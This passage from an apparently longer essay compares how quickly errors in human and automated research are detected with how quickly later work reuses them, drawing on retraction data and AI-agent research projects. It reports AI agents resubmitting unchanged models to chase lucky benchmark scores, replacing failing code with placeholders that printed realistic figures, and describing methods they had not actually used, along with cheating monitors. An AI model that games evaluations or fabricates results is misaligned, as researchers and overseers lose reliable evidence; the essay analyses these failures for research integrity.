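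Honest error alone accounts for 15% of the retractions in rheumatology and 13% in the rest of medicine, so the overall median lags mostly reflect how long journals take to deal with misconduct. This makes them limited evidence about wrong results in general. Some papers retracted for misconduct may not contain a wrong result, as when an author plagiarises a correct one.

### Replications and proofs

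A replication can expose an error without any decision by an editor, occasionally very fast. In July 2023 a team in South Korea posted preprints claiming that a material called LK-99 conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Laboratories in several countries made their own samples, and within about four weeks researchers had traced the apparent signs of superconductivity largely to an impurity, copper sulfide. They could work this quickly because the recipe was simple, the ingredients were cheap, and many people wanted to know the answer.

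Few results get that much attention. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. They counted a replication as successful if it gave a statistically significant result in the original pattern. By this measure, 55.1% of the claims replicated, or 49.3% of the papers when each paper counts once. The median correlation was 0.10 in the replications, compared with 0.25 in the original studies.

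How many of the other results count as wrong depends on how a successful replication is defined. The same project applied thirteen measures, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. Low statistical power is unlikely to explain most of the failures, since the median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. But some of the original effects may have been real but smaller than reported. Because the project selected only positive results, the replications were likely to find somewhat smaller effects even where the effects were real.

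The findings appeared in April 2026, seven to seventeen years after the original papers. The delay for this one check can't be taken as an estimate of the usual delay, because the project chose in advance which publication years to cover.

The Framework for Open and Reproducible Research Training (FORRT) keeps a database of more than 2,100 pairs of original and replication studies, though Weinerova and colleagues, who run it, say it is neither comprehensive nor representative. FORRT's *Studies published in the 2020s* lists 18 replications from 2025 and 2026 whose titles include the year of the original study. These give a rough estimate of the time between a study and its replication, with a median of 14 years and a range of 4 to 47.

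That estimate could be wrong in either direction. It may be too long if authors are more likely to put the year in the title when the original is an old classic, or if some originals had earlier replications, since latency depends on the first. It also leaves out every result still waiting for a replication, which would make it too short. If most results are never replicated, the median wait across all results has no finite value. Even the well-funded project by Tyner and colleagues completed replications for only 164 of the 1,500 papers it judged eligible.

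Checks that need no new data can be much quicker. FORRT also lists a reanalysis of a 2026 study on self-regulated learning that appeared the same year as the study. But such checks can also take years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Percy Heawood found the gap in the proof in 1890, eleven years later. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken finally proved the theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer. Until then, any result that relied on Kempe's proof inherited its error, even though the theorem was true.

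Kempe's readers already had everything they needed in 1879 to find the gap in his proof. In such cases, as in the probe example, much of the delay comes before anyone starts checking. Checking LK-99 required laboratory work but still took far less time, because so many people started at once. Estimates of how long a replication or proof check takes can therefore fall far short of the actual delay.

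### Errors that nobody finds

These lags cover only errors that somebody found, and journals retract very few papers. Venturini and colleagues put the retracted share of papers published in 2021 at 0.12%. Shivantha and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that 5% to 10% of all research papers are problematic. If the true figure were 5%, journals would have retracted about one problematic paper in forty. The assumed rate is very uncertain, but even if the true figure were 0.5%, journals would have retracted only about a quarter of the problematic papers.

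Failed replications do little to close this gap, since journals rarely retract a paper only because another team could not reproduce its result. Most wrong results are therefore never retracted. A Kaplan–Meier curve of the time from publication to retraction for all wrong results, found or not, would probably never fall to one half, so the median lag would be undefined.

The estimated damage depends heavily on which lag is used. The earlier example of a field with a building interval of four years and a fixed lag of two years, which matches the OpenAlex median, had an expected affected set of 1.65 results. The same formula gives 2.9 with the PLoS median of 4.3 years and 33 with the 14-year interval from the FORRT titles. The last figure is twenty times the first for the same field and rate of building, although limited capacity would reduce it. A comparison between human and automated research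 can be wrong by as much if it measures lag by retractions for one and by replications for the other.

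## How fast automated research produces and reuses results

The lag ratio depends only on how soon others build on a result and how soon someone checks it, so an automated system that writes a paper every two hours does not necessarily spread errors that often. Most published figures on automated research, however, are production times, or how long a system takes to produce a result.

Besides FARS, which produced a paper every 2.3 hours, Kong and colleagues mention The AI Scientist, which generated papers for about $15 each, and ARIS, which ran more than 20 experiments overnight. These figures don't show whether anyone used the results.

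Errors compound only when later work reuses earlier results, however fast those results are produced. Suppose a system writes 100 papers and makes a primary error in 10% of them. About ten will be wrong if no paper relies on another, but about 91 will be wrong if each relies on the one before it, even though the production time could be the same.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a complete automated research cycle. Teams of five AI agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix one alignment failure at a time in a small open model. The ten failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's training).

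A run begins with four other agents searching the web for literature and writing a shared survey that describes each published method in enough detail to reproduce it. Each of the five researchers then repeats the following cycle.

1. The agent reads the survey and the scores of earlier methods, searches the web again, and ranks a few ideas.
2. It writes up its preferred idea as a short paper without results. The system locks the text so that the agent cannot later adjust its reasoning to fit the outcome.
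3. A monitor, also running on Claude, reads the code. It blocks any method that uses benchmark data or learns from a stronger model's answers.
4. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks and tests whether its general abilities have dropped sharply. The agent never sees the test questions.
6. The score and code go onto a forum that all five agents can read, and the agent starts its next proposal.

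A team continues for up to 48 hours, or until its scores stop improving. The ten main runs produced between 44 and 221 methods each, with an average of 166. Each agent therefore needed at most about an hour and a half per method, and a typical team produced one about every 17 minutes. (The counts for the ten runs add up to 1,660, while the text of the study gives a total of 1,601, but the difference hardly changes these rates.)

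The study scores each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score it closes. It combines the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scores zero overall if it doesn't improve on every benchmark. The best method for each behavior closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success. The best method for deception closed 82%. It used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a statement planted in them was true, and the model learned to correct the false statements and continue from the true ones.

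Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research, who could spend up to eight hours on each idea. On the seven failures they worked on, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 noisy scores, which makes it look better than it is.

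For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model both on the benchmarks that the agents had optimised and on a further benchmark that they never saw. However, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the revised version of the study, reports that the chosen methods lowered scores for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These drops were within the margin of error, and the test of general ability was too coarse to reject the methods because of them.

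Agents take longer to produce results when they work on larger models. In two week-long runs, teams of 12 agents produced 340 scored versions of a model with 32 billion parameters and 227 of a model with 72 billion. Even with eight GPUs each, agents averaged about six hours per version on the smaller model and nine on the larger. The best version of the larger model appeared 80 hours before the run ended, and none of the 112 later submissions beat it.

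Restricting what the agent may change can shorten the cycle further. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and was allowed to change only the training data. It tested just over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

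### When the agents' results get checked

In the main runs, a method reached the forum only after the evaluator had scored it. The benchmark check therefore had zero verification latency, but other checks came later.

A second monitor searched for cheating after each run ended and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. Other agents could have spent up to two days building on a lucky score before anyone identified it. The harm was probably small, since only one flagged method reached the top three for its failure.

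The researchers also compared the benchmark scores with behaviour in simulated conversations, which another model rated from 1 (safest) to 10. For deception, a method near the middle of the leaderboard averaged 5.4 and the winner 5.7, a difference well within the margin of error. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the mid-ranked method averaged 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Much of the later building may therefore have raised benchmark scores without making the models noticeably safer. The researchers tested only four methods for each failure, too few to tell whether safety stopped improving or only improved more slowly.

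One team optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark and closed 71% of the gap on it. On two related benchmarks that it had not optimised for, its best method widened the gap by 12% on one and closed 2% of it on the other. The team was guided by scores that it got quickly and that may all have been accurate, but they were poor evidence that the model had become more resistant to prompt injection in general.

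Other kinds of failure may take much longer to benchmark. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* warns that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. In those cases, a half-hour benchmark could not screen results before they are reused.

### What agents gain from reading one another's work

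In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) built a preprint server for automated laboratories. Each laboratory is a group of AI agents that reviews literature, runs experiments and writes papers. The laboratories looked for prompting techniques to help a small model, GPT-4o mini, solve the 500 mathematics problems in the MATH-500 benchmark. Before writing a new paper, a laboratory reviewed five earlier papers by agents and five from the ordinary preprint literature.

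Over 40 papers, one laboratory raised the best accuracy from 70.2% to 78.2%. When the agents could not read earlier agent papers, accuracy levelled off just below 74%. Three more single-laboratory runs averaged 77.4%, so the benefit of reuse does not seem to come from one lucky run. However, all the runs worked on the same task.

Sharing between laboratories also saved time. Three laboratories working in parallel reached 76.2% after seven papers, whereas a single laboratory needed 23. The three eventually reached 79.8%, but by then they had together written 120 papers, three times as many as the single laboratory.

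Anthropic's researchers tested the value of sharing by removing the forum from a run on sycophancy. Without the forum, the best method closed 17.1% of the gap instead of 23.3%. This is weak evidence, because they tried each condition only once and repeated runs of the same condition can differ by more than these two results did.

On AgentRxiv, other laboratories could read a paper as soon as its authors uploaded it. A paper took 1.36 hours to produce on average, so a follow-up could appear within an hour or two. As the collection grew, the time between readings of most papers would increase. If a single laboratory read five agent papers for each new paper it produced, choosing them evenly from a stock of 20, it would read each one about every five hours. Doubling the stock to 40 would double that interval. The time before another paper relied on a given result would be longer still, since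 a new paper need not rely on everything its authors read.

Some of the papers contained fabricated results. When code failed, the agents' repair tool sometimes deleted the core of the method or replaced it with a placeholder. The program then sometimes printed realistic accuracy figures without running any experiment. Other papers described a method the agents could not run. For example, some plans relied on a setting that controls randomness in a model's answers, which users could not change on certain models. The agents removed the setting to make the code work, then wrote the paper as if they had used it.

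Schmidgall and Moor checked code and output by hand before they reported any accuracy figures, which protects the published totals. But uploads were available to the agents immediately, so a laboratory could use a fabricated result before any person had examined it.

### Leading results and average results

*Agora* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) provides much better data on reuse. In this study at the chip company NVIDIA, 13 AI agents worked for nearly 12 days on one problem, which was to set the weights of a small language model using 141 other models and no training data. Nobody assigned the agents tasks. They coordinated through a shared record in which every contribution cited the earlier ones it built on.

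The agents published 1,703 contributions, of which 1,124 included a score. On most days they published about 170, or roughly one per agent every two hours. They reduced the model's prediction error from 3.39 to 1.899 bits per byte. The first 18 scored attempts achieved about 98% of that reduction. There was no comparison run without sharing, so we don't know how much the shared record helped.

Agents quickly built on leading results. Of the 232 contributions that set a new best score, 194 had follow-up work from another agent's account within six hours. In at least half of those 194 cases, three or more accounts had built on the result by then, an average of at least one every two hours.

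Most contributions attracted much less work. The record contains about 1,730 links between contributions, excluding those from verifications, or roughly one per contribution over the whole run. If the agents published at a steady rate, the average building interval was very roughly six days, around seventy times the interval for a leading result. An average over all results would therefore badly understate how quickly an error in a leading result could spread.

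These links are better evidence of dependence than ordinary citations are. The best method at the end of the run was a chain of 73 pieces of code, each of which modified the model produced by the piece before it. Its recorded ancestry included work from 15 accounts.

Even so, a wrong score early in the chain would not make later scores wrong, because the agents retested the whole model after each change. The scores depended much more on the evaluator, which always used the same 200 texts. If those texts were a poor sample, the error would affect every score in the project.

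Negative results and explanations lack this protection. Agents labelled 60 contributions as negative or null results, and later agents cited such contributions when deciding what to try. If one of these results wrongly ruled out a promising approach, other agents might avoid it and never obtain the score that would expose the mistake. The agents also suggested why progress had stalled, citing causes such as the limits of the method they were all refining, but nobody tested these explanations independently.

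### Waiting for an independent check

Agora's agents could also rerun one another's work. They posted 165 verifications covering 95 contributions and reported no failures. If the 95 had been a random sample, this would suggest that no more than about 3% of contributions had scores that could not be reproduced. But the agents chose what to verify, so the rate among the other contributions could be higher.

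At most 8.5% of the scored contributions received an independent rerun. Even among the 144 ancestors of the best method, agents had reproduced only 40. Most contributions were still waiting for this check when the run ended, so the median wait was too long to observe.

A rerun is also a narrow check. The last recorded improvement was 0.0000003 bits per byte, while moving the same code to a different type of GPU could change the score by about 0.001. An exact rerun on the same hardware would confirm the improvement but would not show that it matters.

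Two mistakes during the run took very different amounts of time to fix. On 5 May, an agent posted an untested idea with a placeholder score of −1, which put it at the top of the leaderboard. The operators wrote a fix that afternoon. A fault in the service that displayed links between contributions lasted until 3 May, a week into the run. The service returned at most 200 contributions at a time and left out many of the links, which is harder to notice than an impossible score in first place.

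Ding and colleagues examined nine systems that could run a full research loop on their own. Only one had an externally validated check inside its loop, and it predates agents based on language models. In seven others, the loop only reran experiments mechanically. The developers of the remaining system claimed to have a stronger check, but nobody outside had confirmed it.

### Output at the scale of a laboratory

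AI companies' own figures suggest that automated research is growing quickly. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led the work. It also reported that about 30,000 agents were running at once.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated "research intern". The company defines this as a system that works under human direction and can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's figures are self-reported and describe how much work the agents do. Nobody can calculate a building interval from them without knowing which results other projects went on to use.

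In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, faster than outside mathematicians could check them. Many came with Lean proofs, and the company acknowledged that results without a formal proof could contain errors. Celik and Al-Hashimi noted that some have needed revision or withdrawal. It is too early to count reliably how many results outside mathematicians will confirm or refute, or to know whether anyone will build on them.

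If a specialist needed two weeks to check each manuscript (an invented figure), checking all 722 would take one person about 28 years. A hundred specialists could finish in about three and a half months, if enough of them had the right expertise and wanted to do it. Lean can check the formal proofs much faster, but it can't check whether they match the manuscripts' claims.

This backlog does not yet mean that errors are compounding. There are only about two manuscripts for each family of problems, so they seem unlikely to form long chains in which each result depends on the last. If mathematicians wait for a check before using a result, a wrong manuscript will mostly waste its reviewers' time. The risk would rise if other AI systems began to use the unformalised results as lemmas, because they could build on those results much faster than specialists could review them.

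### Lag ratios for human and automated research

The table combines these figures with the human lags from the previous section and the same invented four-year building interval as before.

The building intervals for automated research come from Agora and are two hours for a leading result and six days for an average one. The latency in the row for end-of-run checks is based on Anthropic's 48-hour limit. A method posted at a random time in a 48-hour run waits an average of 24 hours to be checked. The one-week latency for human review is an assumption.

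| Type of research and check | Verification latency | Building interval | Lag ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human science, retraction | 2 years (measured) | 4 years (assumed) | 0.5 |
| Human science, replication | 14 years (rough estimate) | 4 years (assumed) | 3.5 |
| Automated loop, benchmark score before posting | 0 (set by the design) | 2 hours (estimated) | 0 |
| Automated loop, check at the end of a run, leading result | 24 hours (calculated) | 2 hours (estimated) | 12 |
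| Automated loop, human review, average result | 7 days (assumed) | 6 days (estimated) | 1.2 |
| Automated loop, human review, leading result | 7 days (assumed) | 2 hours (estimated) | 84 |

None of these ratios is fully measured. The automated intervals are based on all recorded reuse. If they included only cases where the later result depends on the earlier one, they would probably be longer and the ratios lower. The intervals also come from a single project in which every agent worked on the same problem. Agents working on many unrelated questions would have less reason to build on one another's results.

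The ratio of 84 is not directly comparable with the human figures, which assume an average result. Human researchers also take up a few exciting findings very quickly. The average automated result is a fairer comparison, and its ratio of 1.2 falls between the two human figures. On these numbers, automation with a one-week review would not be clearly worse than human science for ordinary results.

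Leading results are the greater concern. At Agora's rate, agents would publish about 1,200 contributions during a one-week review, so at most that many could inherit an error. To bring the ratio for a leading result down to 0.5, a reviewer would have to finish within an hour after it is posted.

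## Which later work inherits an error, and whether corrections reach it

Agora's agents could publish about 1,200 contributions during a one-week review, but most would probably not rely on the result under review. How many inherit an error depends on how often later work relies on an earlier result, and how many stay wrong depends on whether anyone revises them after the error is found. Nearly all the evidence on both questions comes from human science. Most of it consists of citation counts, because databases record citations and hardly anyone records which results a paper depends on.

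### How often citing papers pass a result on

Van der Vet and Nijveen (2016), in *Propagation of errors in citation networks*, followed every chain of citations leading back to one retracted paper. That paper, published in *Nature* by Narayan and colleagues in December 2012, reported that blocking a protein called SIRT2 prevents a form of cell death. Other groups could not reproduce the finding, and the paper was retracted in February 2014, 14 months after publication. By March 2015 its citation network had grown to 1,626 papers, from 187 a year earlier. Only 57 of the 1,626 cited the *Nature* paper directly. The others cited one of those 57, or a paper further along the chain.

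Van der Vet and Nijveen read all 57. Most simply repeated the finding. All but one of the 28 reviews presented it as fact. The 26 original studies mostly cited it as background in the introduction or as supporting evidence in the discussion. Only three of their citations appeared in a results section and one in a methods section.

This pattern suggests that few of the 26 studies depended heavily on the finding. An introduction usually explains why someone ran an experiment, and a mistaken reason for running it doesn't weaken the evidence for the result. A discussion can depend more on earlier work, for instance when researchers combine their own data with the SIRT2 finding to explain how a drug works. An error in the finding would then affect the explanation but not the data.

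To look for indirect spread, van der Vet and Nijveen searched a large database for papers on both sirtuins (the family of proteins that includes SIRT2) and this form of cell death, and found 391. Ten of these were in the citation network but did not cite the *Nature* paper directly, and none of the ten repeated its result. One made a similar claim about SIRT2, but took it from a source outside the network.

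They attribute this to the paper's fame. Anyone writing about SIRT2 and cell death would know it and cite it directly, whereas a finding from an obscure journal might lose the link to its source as it spread. The search could also have missed some cases because it covered only papers that matched its keywords. The chains had also had little more than two years to form, and about two thirds of the papers in the network had not yet been cited.

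*Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) describes a case with a different outcome, in which an earlier study tracked the use of a retracted report of a fraudulent clinical trial. The study started with 35 papers that had described the trial's methods or results after the retraction, then examined 161 papers that cited those 35. Of the 161, 23 (one in seven) relied on information from the trial without citing it, so a reader who checked their reference lists for retracted work would not have found the trial. Relying on a paper's information is closer to dependence than citing the paper is, although some of the 23 may have reached conclusions that would stand without that information.

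Two later papers, by researchers unconnected with Narayan's team or its critics, suggest that the SIRT2 finding may have been right after all. If so, the papers that repeated it inherited no error. A retraction is good evidence that something is wrong with a paper, but it doesn't prove the main claim false.

### Citation distance and later retraction

Two much larger studies seem at first to show that errors spread widely through citations. *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) started from 39,449 retracted papers and sorted papers published before 2014 by their distance from a retracted one, up to six citation steps. It compared each paper's yearly citations with the number expected for papers of the same age in the same journal and field, and called the shortfall harm. In the fourth year, the median shortfall was 19% for papers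 that cited retracted work directly, 27% for those two steps away and 47% for those six steps away.

This kind of harm is a loss of citations, which is an unreliable sign of inherited error because a paper that relies on a false result may still be cited often, and a sound paper rarely. It would also be strange for inherited error to increase with distance from the original result, since each extra step is another chance for the dependence to break. If three in ten citing papers depended on the paper they cite, fewer than one in a thousand chains of six citations would carry an error to the end.

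Part of the shortfall may arise because a few papers in any journal collect a large share of its citations. A typical paper therefore falls below the journal's average whether or not it cites retracted work, directly or indirectly. The results also vary widely. Among papers that cited retracted work directly, the middle half in the fourth year ranged from 68% fewer citations than expected to 63% more.

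Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, used an outcome closer to error, namely later retraction. The study covered 10.5 million biomedical papers published from 2015 to 2023 and not yet retracted by the end of January 2024. It counted how many already retracted papers each one cited, fixed those counts, and then recorded which of the 10.5 million were retracted by the end of October 2026.

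Journals retracted 0.035% of the papers that cited no retracted work and 0.27% of those that cited one retracted paper. Among papers other than reviews, the rate was 2.3% for those that cited five or more, though that figure is based on only ten retractions. Some of the difference arises because certain journals publish many bad papers that cite one another. When Mohasel Arjomandi compared only papers from the same journal and year, the odds of a later retraction were still 2.99 times as high for papers that cited retracted work (95% confidence interval 2.73 to 3.27). Longer reference lists did not explain the difference.

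An odds ratio of three is a substantial association, but inheritance is only one possible explanation. Paper mills, businesses that sell fake papers, may cite their own products. A careless author may both choose poor sources and make errors of their own. Mohasel Arjomandi also found that papers cited by a retracted paper were even more likely to be retracted later, with an odds ratio of 3.76. A paper cannot inherit an error from a later one that cites it, so common causes must explain this reverse association, and they could explain much of the forward one too.

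The study also can't show that inheritance is rare. Of the 218,561 papers that cited retracted work, journals retracted 683 during the study, or about 0.3%. But a journal may not retract a paper after a result it relied on has failed, just as C stood after A failed in the probe example. Counting later retractions therefore misses inherited errors that nobody acted on and includes errors that the citing authors made themselves.

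### Five structures from one program

The protein structures from Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute are a clearer case of dependence. The group used X-ray crystallography, which works out how a protein's atoms are arranged from the way its crystals scatter X-rays. In 2001 the group published a structure of MsbA, a protein that moves fatty molecules across a bacterium's membrane. By 2005 it had published four more papers on MsbA and EmrE, another transport protein.

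All five structures were wrong. *Science* reported in *A Scientist's Nightmare* (2006) that the error came from a homemade data-analysis program. A sign error in the program had reversed the molecules' handedness. *Science* also reported that Chang and his colleagues were retracting three papers in the journal and had found two more wrong structures in papers published elsewhere. Ma and Chang (2007) retracted the EmrE structure in *PNAS*.

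The error originated in the program, and all five papers inherited it. Following citations would have been a poor way to find them, because MsbA and EmrE belong to different protein families and the link between their structures was the program. Someone who learned only that the first MsbA structure was wrong would have had little reason to suspect EmrE, but knowing about the program would have led them to check both at once.

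The sign error may not have been the only problem. According to the later review *Structures of ABC transporters*, Chang's group determined the MsbA structure carelessly, and the case is a warning against relying on low-quality data. Jeffrey (2009), in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, also examined the methods behind the structure rather than treating the mistake as a programming accident. A careful reviewer with access to the data might therefore have found a problem without seeing the faulty code.

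The error also spread beyond Chang's group. The blog post *Sign Error => Five Papers Retracted* (2007) quotes the biochemist Gregory Petsko, who wrote that other laboratories had spent five years interpreting their own data in terms of the wrong structures. Chang apologised to people who had used the structures and reached incorrect results. The Scientist reported that the five papers had been cited 729 times, but the count does not show how many of the citing papers reached wrong conclusions.

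### When use exposes an error and when it hides one

One objection to the whole argument about lag is that using a result also tests it. On this view, a wrong result cannot support much further work because that work will soon fail. A heavily used result would then have a short verification latency, as in the model where any affected result can reveal the error.

The Chang case supports the objection up to a point. In September 2006, Dawson and Locher published the structure of Sav1866, a transporter related to MsbA, and it looked quite different from Chang's MsbA structure. Pincock's *Swiss Structures* describes how their result led to a complete rethinking of how these transporters are built and to the five retractions. Dawson and Locher were working on the next protein in the same field, and their result was a good test because it used new data that had not been processed with Chang's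 program.

But in those five years, other researchers had found evidence against the structure. David Clarke's team at the University of Toronto struggled to persuade journals to accept biochemical studies that contradicted it, according to a *Science* news report quoted in *A Sign, a Flipped Structure, and a Scientific Flameout of Epic Proportions*. Petsko knew of at least one researcher who lost a grant because his data disagreed with the structure. These researchers had tested the structure by using it, and their data didn't fit, but reviewers assumed the published structure was right and concluded that the new data must be wrong.

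Chang's own later papers also hid the error, because a reader could easily have taken them as growing support, although the whole series depended on the same program. The 2005 paper reported the group's third structure of MsbA. Gawrylewski notes in *Retracted structures* that it built on the 2001 structure and proposed a theory of how MsbA flips fatty molecules from one side of the membrane to the other.

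A conflict with earlier work is also ambiguous for the person who finds it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of published results in a field are sound. A laboratory that builds on a wrong result gets data that conflict with it 90% of the time, and one that builds on a sound result gets conflicting data 20% of the time through mistakes of its own. After one conflict, the chance that the published result is wrong is

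(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 19%

So the laboratory is right to suspect its own work first. If three laboratories independently find a conflict and compare notes, the chance that the published result is wrong rises to 83%. If all three keep quiet, each can still reasonably think the result is probably sound, and a fourth laboratory will start out 95% confident in it. The PhD students who fail to replicate a result and blame themselves are in this position. Each of them is reasoning sensibly, but the field loses the evidence because they don't report their failed replications.

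Citation data suggest that heavy use does not reliably expose errors. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) examined 80 papers that three large projects had tried to replicate. Papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than papers that succeeded. Many of those citations came from people who never tested the finding, so this is weak evidence about researchers who built experiments on it. Still, if popularity brought effective scrutiny, we would expect the popular papers to have replicated more often. Experts who bet on the replications beforehand predicted the outcomes fairly well, so doubts evidently existed but had not stopped others from citing the papers.

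Using a result therefore tests it best when the later result would be visibly different if the earlier one were wrong, and when people will believe and publish a conflict between the two. LK-99 met both conditions, since anyone could make a sample and laboratories were competing to report what they saw. In automated research, Agora's agents retested the whole model after each change, so an exaggerated score early in the chain would soon be corrected. On AgentRxiv, by contrast, the repair tool sometimes replaced failing code with a placeholder that printed realistic figures. If the code had failed because an earlier paper was wrong, the repair would have destroyed the evidence of the error and produced another paper that seemed to agree with the earlier one.

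### How far corrections reach

Measuring how far corrections reach would require a list of all the work that depends on a wrong result and a record of what happened to each item. The closest available figure comes from a small study that Huang and colleagues mention. Its investigators flagged 88 articles that cited retracted papers and wrote to each article's authors, who replied for 44 articles and took some corrective action for 11.

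The number of articles that depended on the retracted work is again unknown. If all 88 did, corrections reached 12.5% of them. If only 20 did, and those included the 11 corrected articles, corrections reached 55%. In either case, it is discouraging that half the authors did not respond.

Researchers have also checked whether people who cite a discredited paper mention the problem. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy took 34 papers that had failed to replicate and read roughly 2,000 later papers that cited them. Only 12% acknowledged the failure. The share was 15% for papers from *Nature* and *Science*, 12% for psychology and 9% for economics. The share did not clearly rise over time. In psychology, it rose to 21% in 2018 and fell to 7% in 2019.

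Even a formal retraction often goes unmentioned. Hsiao and Schneider collected 13,252 passages, mostly single sentences, that cited retracted biomedical papers after the year of the retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. In the SIRT2 case, two papers out of 57 did, but 37 of the 57 were already in the database within two weeks of the retraction and had little or no chance to mention it. Both papers that mentioned it were among the other 20, so two out of 20 is the fairer figure.

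Citing papers mention a retraction more often when the case is famous. In one study that Hsiao and Schneider list, almost half the later citations of two retracted Covid-19 papers mentioned the retraction. For Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, the share was 72% from 2011 to 2018. Some of the citing papers were presumably about the scandal itself.

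The figures are low partly because authors can easily miss a retraction. Van der Vet and Nijveen found the SIRT2 paper at the top of a Google Scholar search, with no warning, more than a year after its retraction. *Nature* had stamped "retracted" across every page of the online version, but someone who had saved a copy earlier or who took the claim from a review would not see the stamp.

These studies count new citations, so they don't measure whether corrections reach work that already exists. A low rate of acknowledgement shows that many authors either don't know about the correction or don't think it worth mentioning, but their conclusions may not rely on the discredited result, and earlier authors may have revised theirs.

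Corrections do reduce new citations. Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl (2022), in *Self-correction in science*, compared more than 3,000 retracted papers with a similar number of unretracted papers from the same journals and years. The table gives the average number of citations a year in the five years before and after the retraction, or in as many of those years as the data covered. "Early" means the journal retracted the paper within two years of publication.

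| Group | Retracted, before | Retracted, after | Controls, before | Controls, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 4.85 | 1.93 | 3.88 | 4.73 |
| Early retraction | 0.62 | 1.53 | 0.57 | 5.09 |
| Late retraction | 5.46 | 2.15 | 4.40 | 4.50 |

After retraction, the papers received about 60% fewer citations than the controls. Mohasel Arjomandi found a similar drop in a separate sample of 11,788 papers, which received 34% fewer citations than their controls in the year after retraction and 53% fewer the year after that.

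A failed replication has a much smaller effect. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that papers that failed to replicate received about 15 more citations a year than those that replicated, and that this gap narrowed by only about one citation a year after the replications appeared, which was not statistically significant. In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) studied a larger sample of 228 papers that failed to replicate and estimated an average citation decline of 14%, which grew over time. The two results are compatible, because the first study, with 80 papers and a few years of follow-up, had little chance of detecting a decline of that size.

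A drop in citations after a correction probably means that the building rate b in the earlier formulas also falls. If new dependence fell by 60% along with citations, the affected set would keep growing at 40% of its earlier rate, and existing dependents would remain as wrong as before. Corrections may also reduce citations to sound work. Mohasel Arjomandi cites research showing that articles related to a retracted paper lose 5% to 10% of their own citations, and some of those articles are presumably sound.

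### Whether later retractions work better

In simulations by LaCroix and colleagues, delaying a retraction surprisingly sometimes left fewer people with a false belief. In their model, a retraction passes only to people who already believe the finding. Kühberger and colleagues' data on early and late retraction bear on this result.

The timing of a retraction affects its chance of being passed on. Suppose two people chosen at random from a population of 100 meet in each round. If one person believes the finding and one other knows about the retraction, the chance that these two meet in a given round is 1 in 4,950. If the other 99 people already believe the finding when the retraction arrives, the person who knows about it will pass it on to anyone they meet, and the chance of that happening in a given round is 1 in 50.

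LaCroix and colleagues prove that if people in a connected network never stop sharing a retraction, every false belief eventually disappears, whether the retraction comes early or late. In the simulations where delaying the retraction helped, each person stopped sharing news after 200 rounds, so someone who received the retraction early could stop sharing it before meeting someone who held the false belief.

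Retractions also worked better when they came from the person who had introduced the false finding, because they could spread through the same connections as the finding. They worked worse when they began in a separate community where few people had heard of it. A failed replication published in another field's journal would face a similar problem.

Memon and colleagues used the comparison of highly cited and less cited papers described earlier to test the idea that people pass on a retraction when it is relevant to them. They also counted mentions of each paper in the news, on social media and elsewhere online in the year around its retraction. Among 3,271 papers, each additional citation a paper already had went with about 0.2 more mentions, which fits this idea.

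In their analysis of online mentions, the time between publication and retraction had no significant effect on how much attention a paper received once other factors, including citations, were held constant. A well-known paper attracts more attention when a journal retracts it, but waiting longer doesn't appear to increase that attention further. The table from Kühberger and colleagues also shows no benefit from delay and, if anything, suggests that earlier retraction reduces citations more. After retraction, papers retracted early received 70% fewer citations than their controls, and papers retracted late received 52% fewer. Journals did not choose at random which papers to retract early, so other differences between the two groups may be responsible.

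In the model, waiting longer misled more people. The average time they held the false belief barely changed for delays of up to 200 rounds in a population of 100, but rose with longer delays. These harms are greater in research, because people act on a belief while they hold it.

The earlier formula for a fixed lag gives a rough estimate of how much further a later correction would have to reach to leave no more dependents wrong than an earlier one. With a building interval of four years, a wrong result gains on average 0.65 affected dependents in two years and 1.72 in four. If a correction after two years reaches 10% of the dependents, an average of 0.58 remain wrong. A correction after four years would have to reach 66% to leave no more than that. Memon and colleagues say that the simulations do not provide enough evidence to support policy proposals. They advise publicising retractions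 of little-known papers more actively and explaining why each retraction matters to the field.

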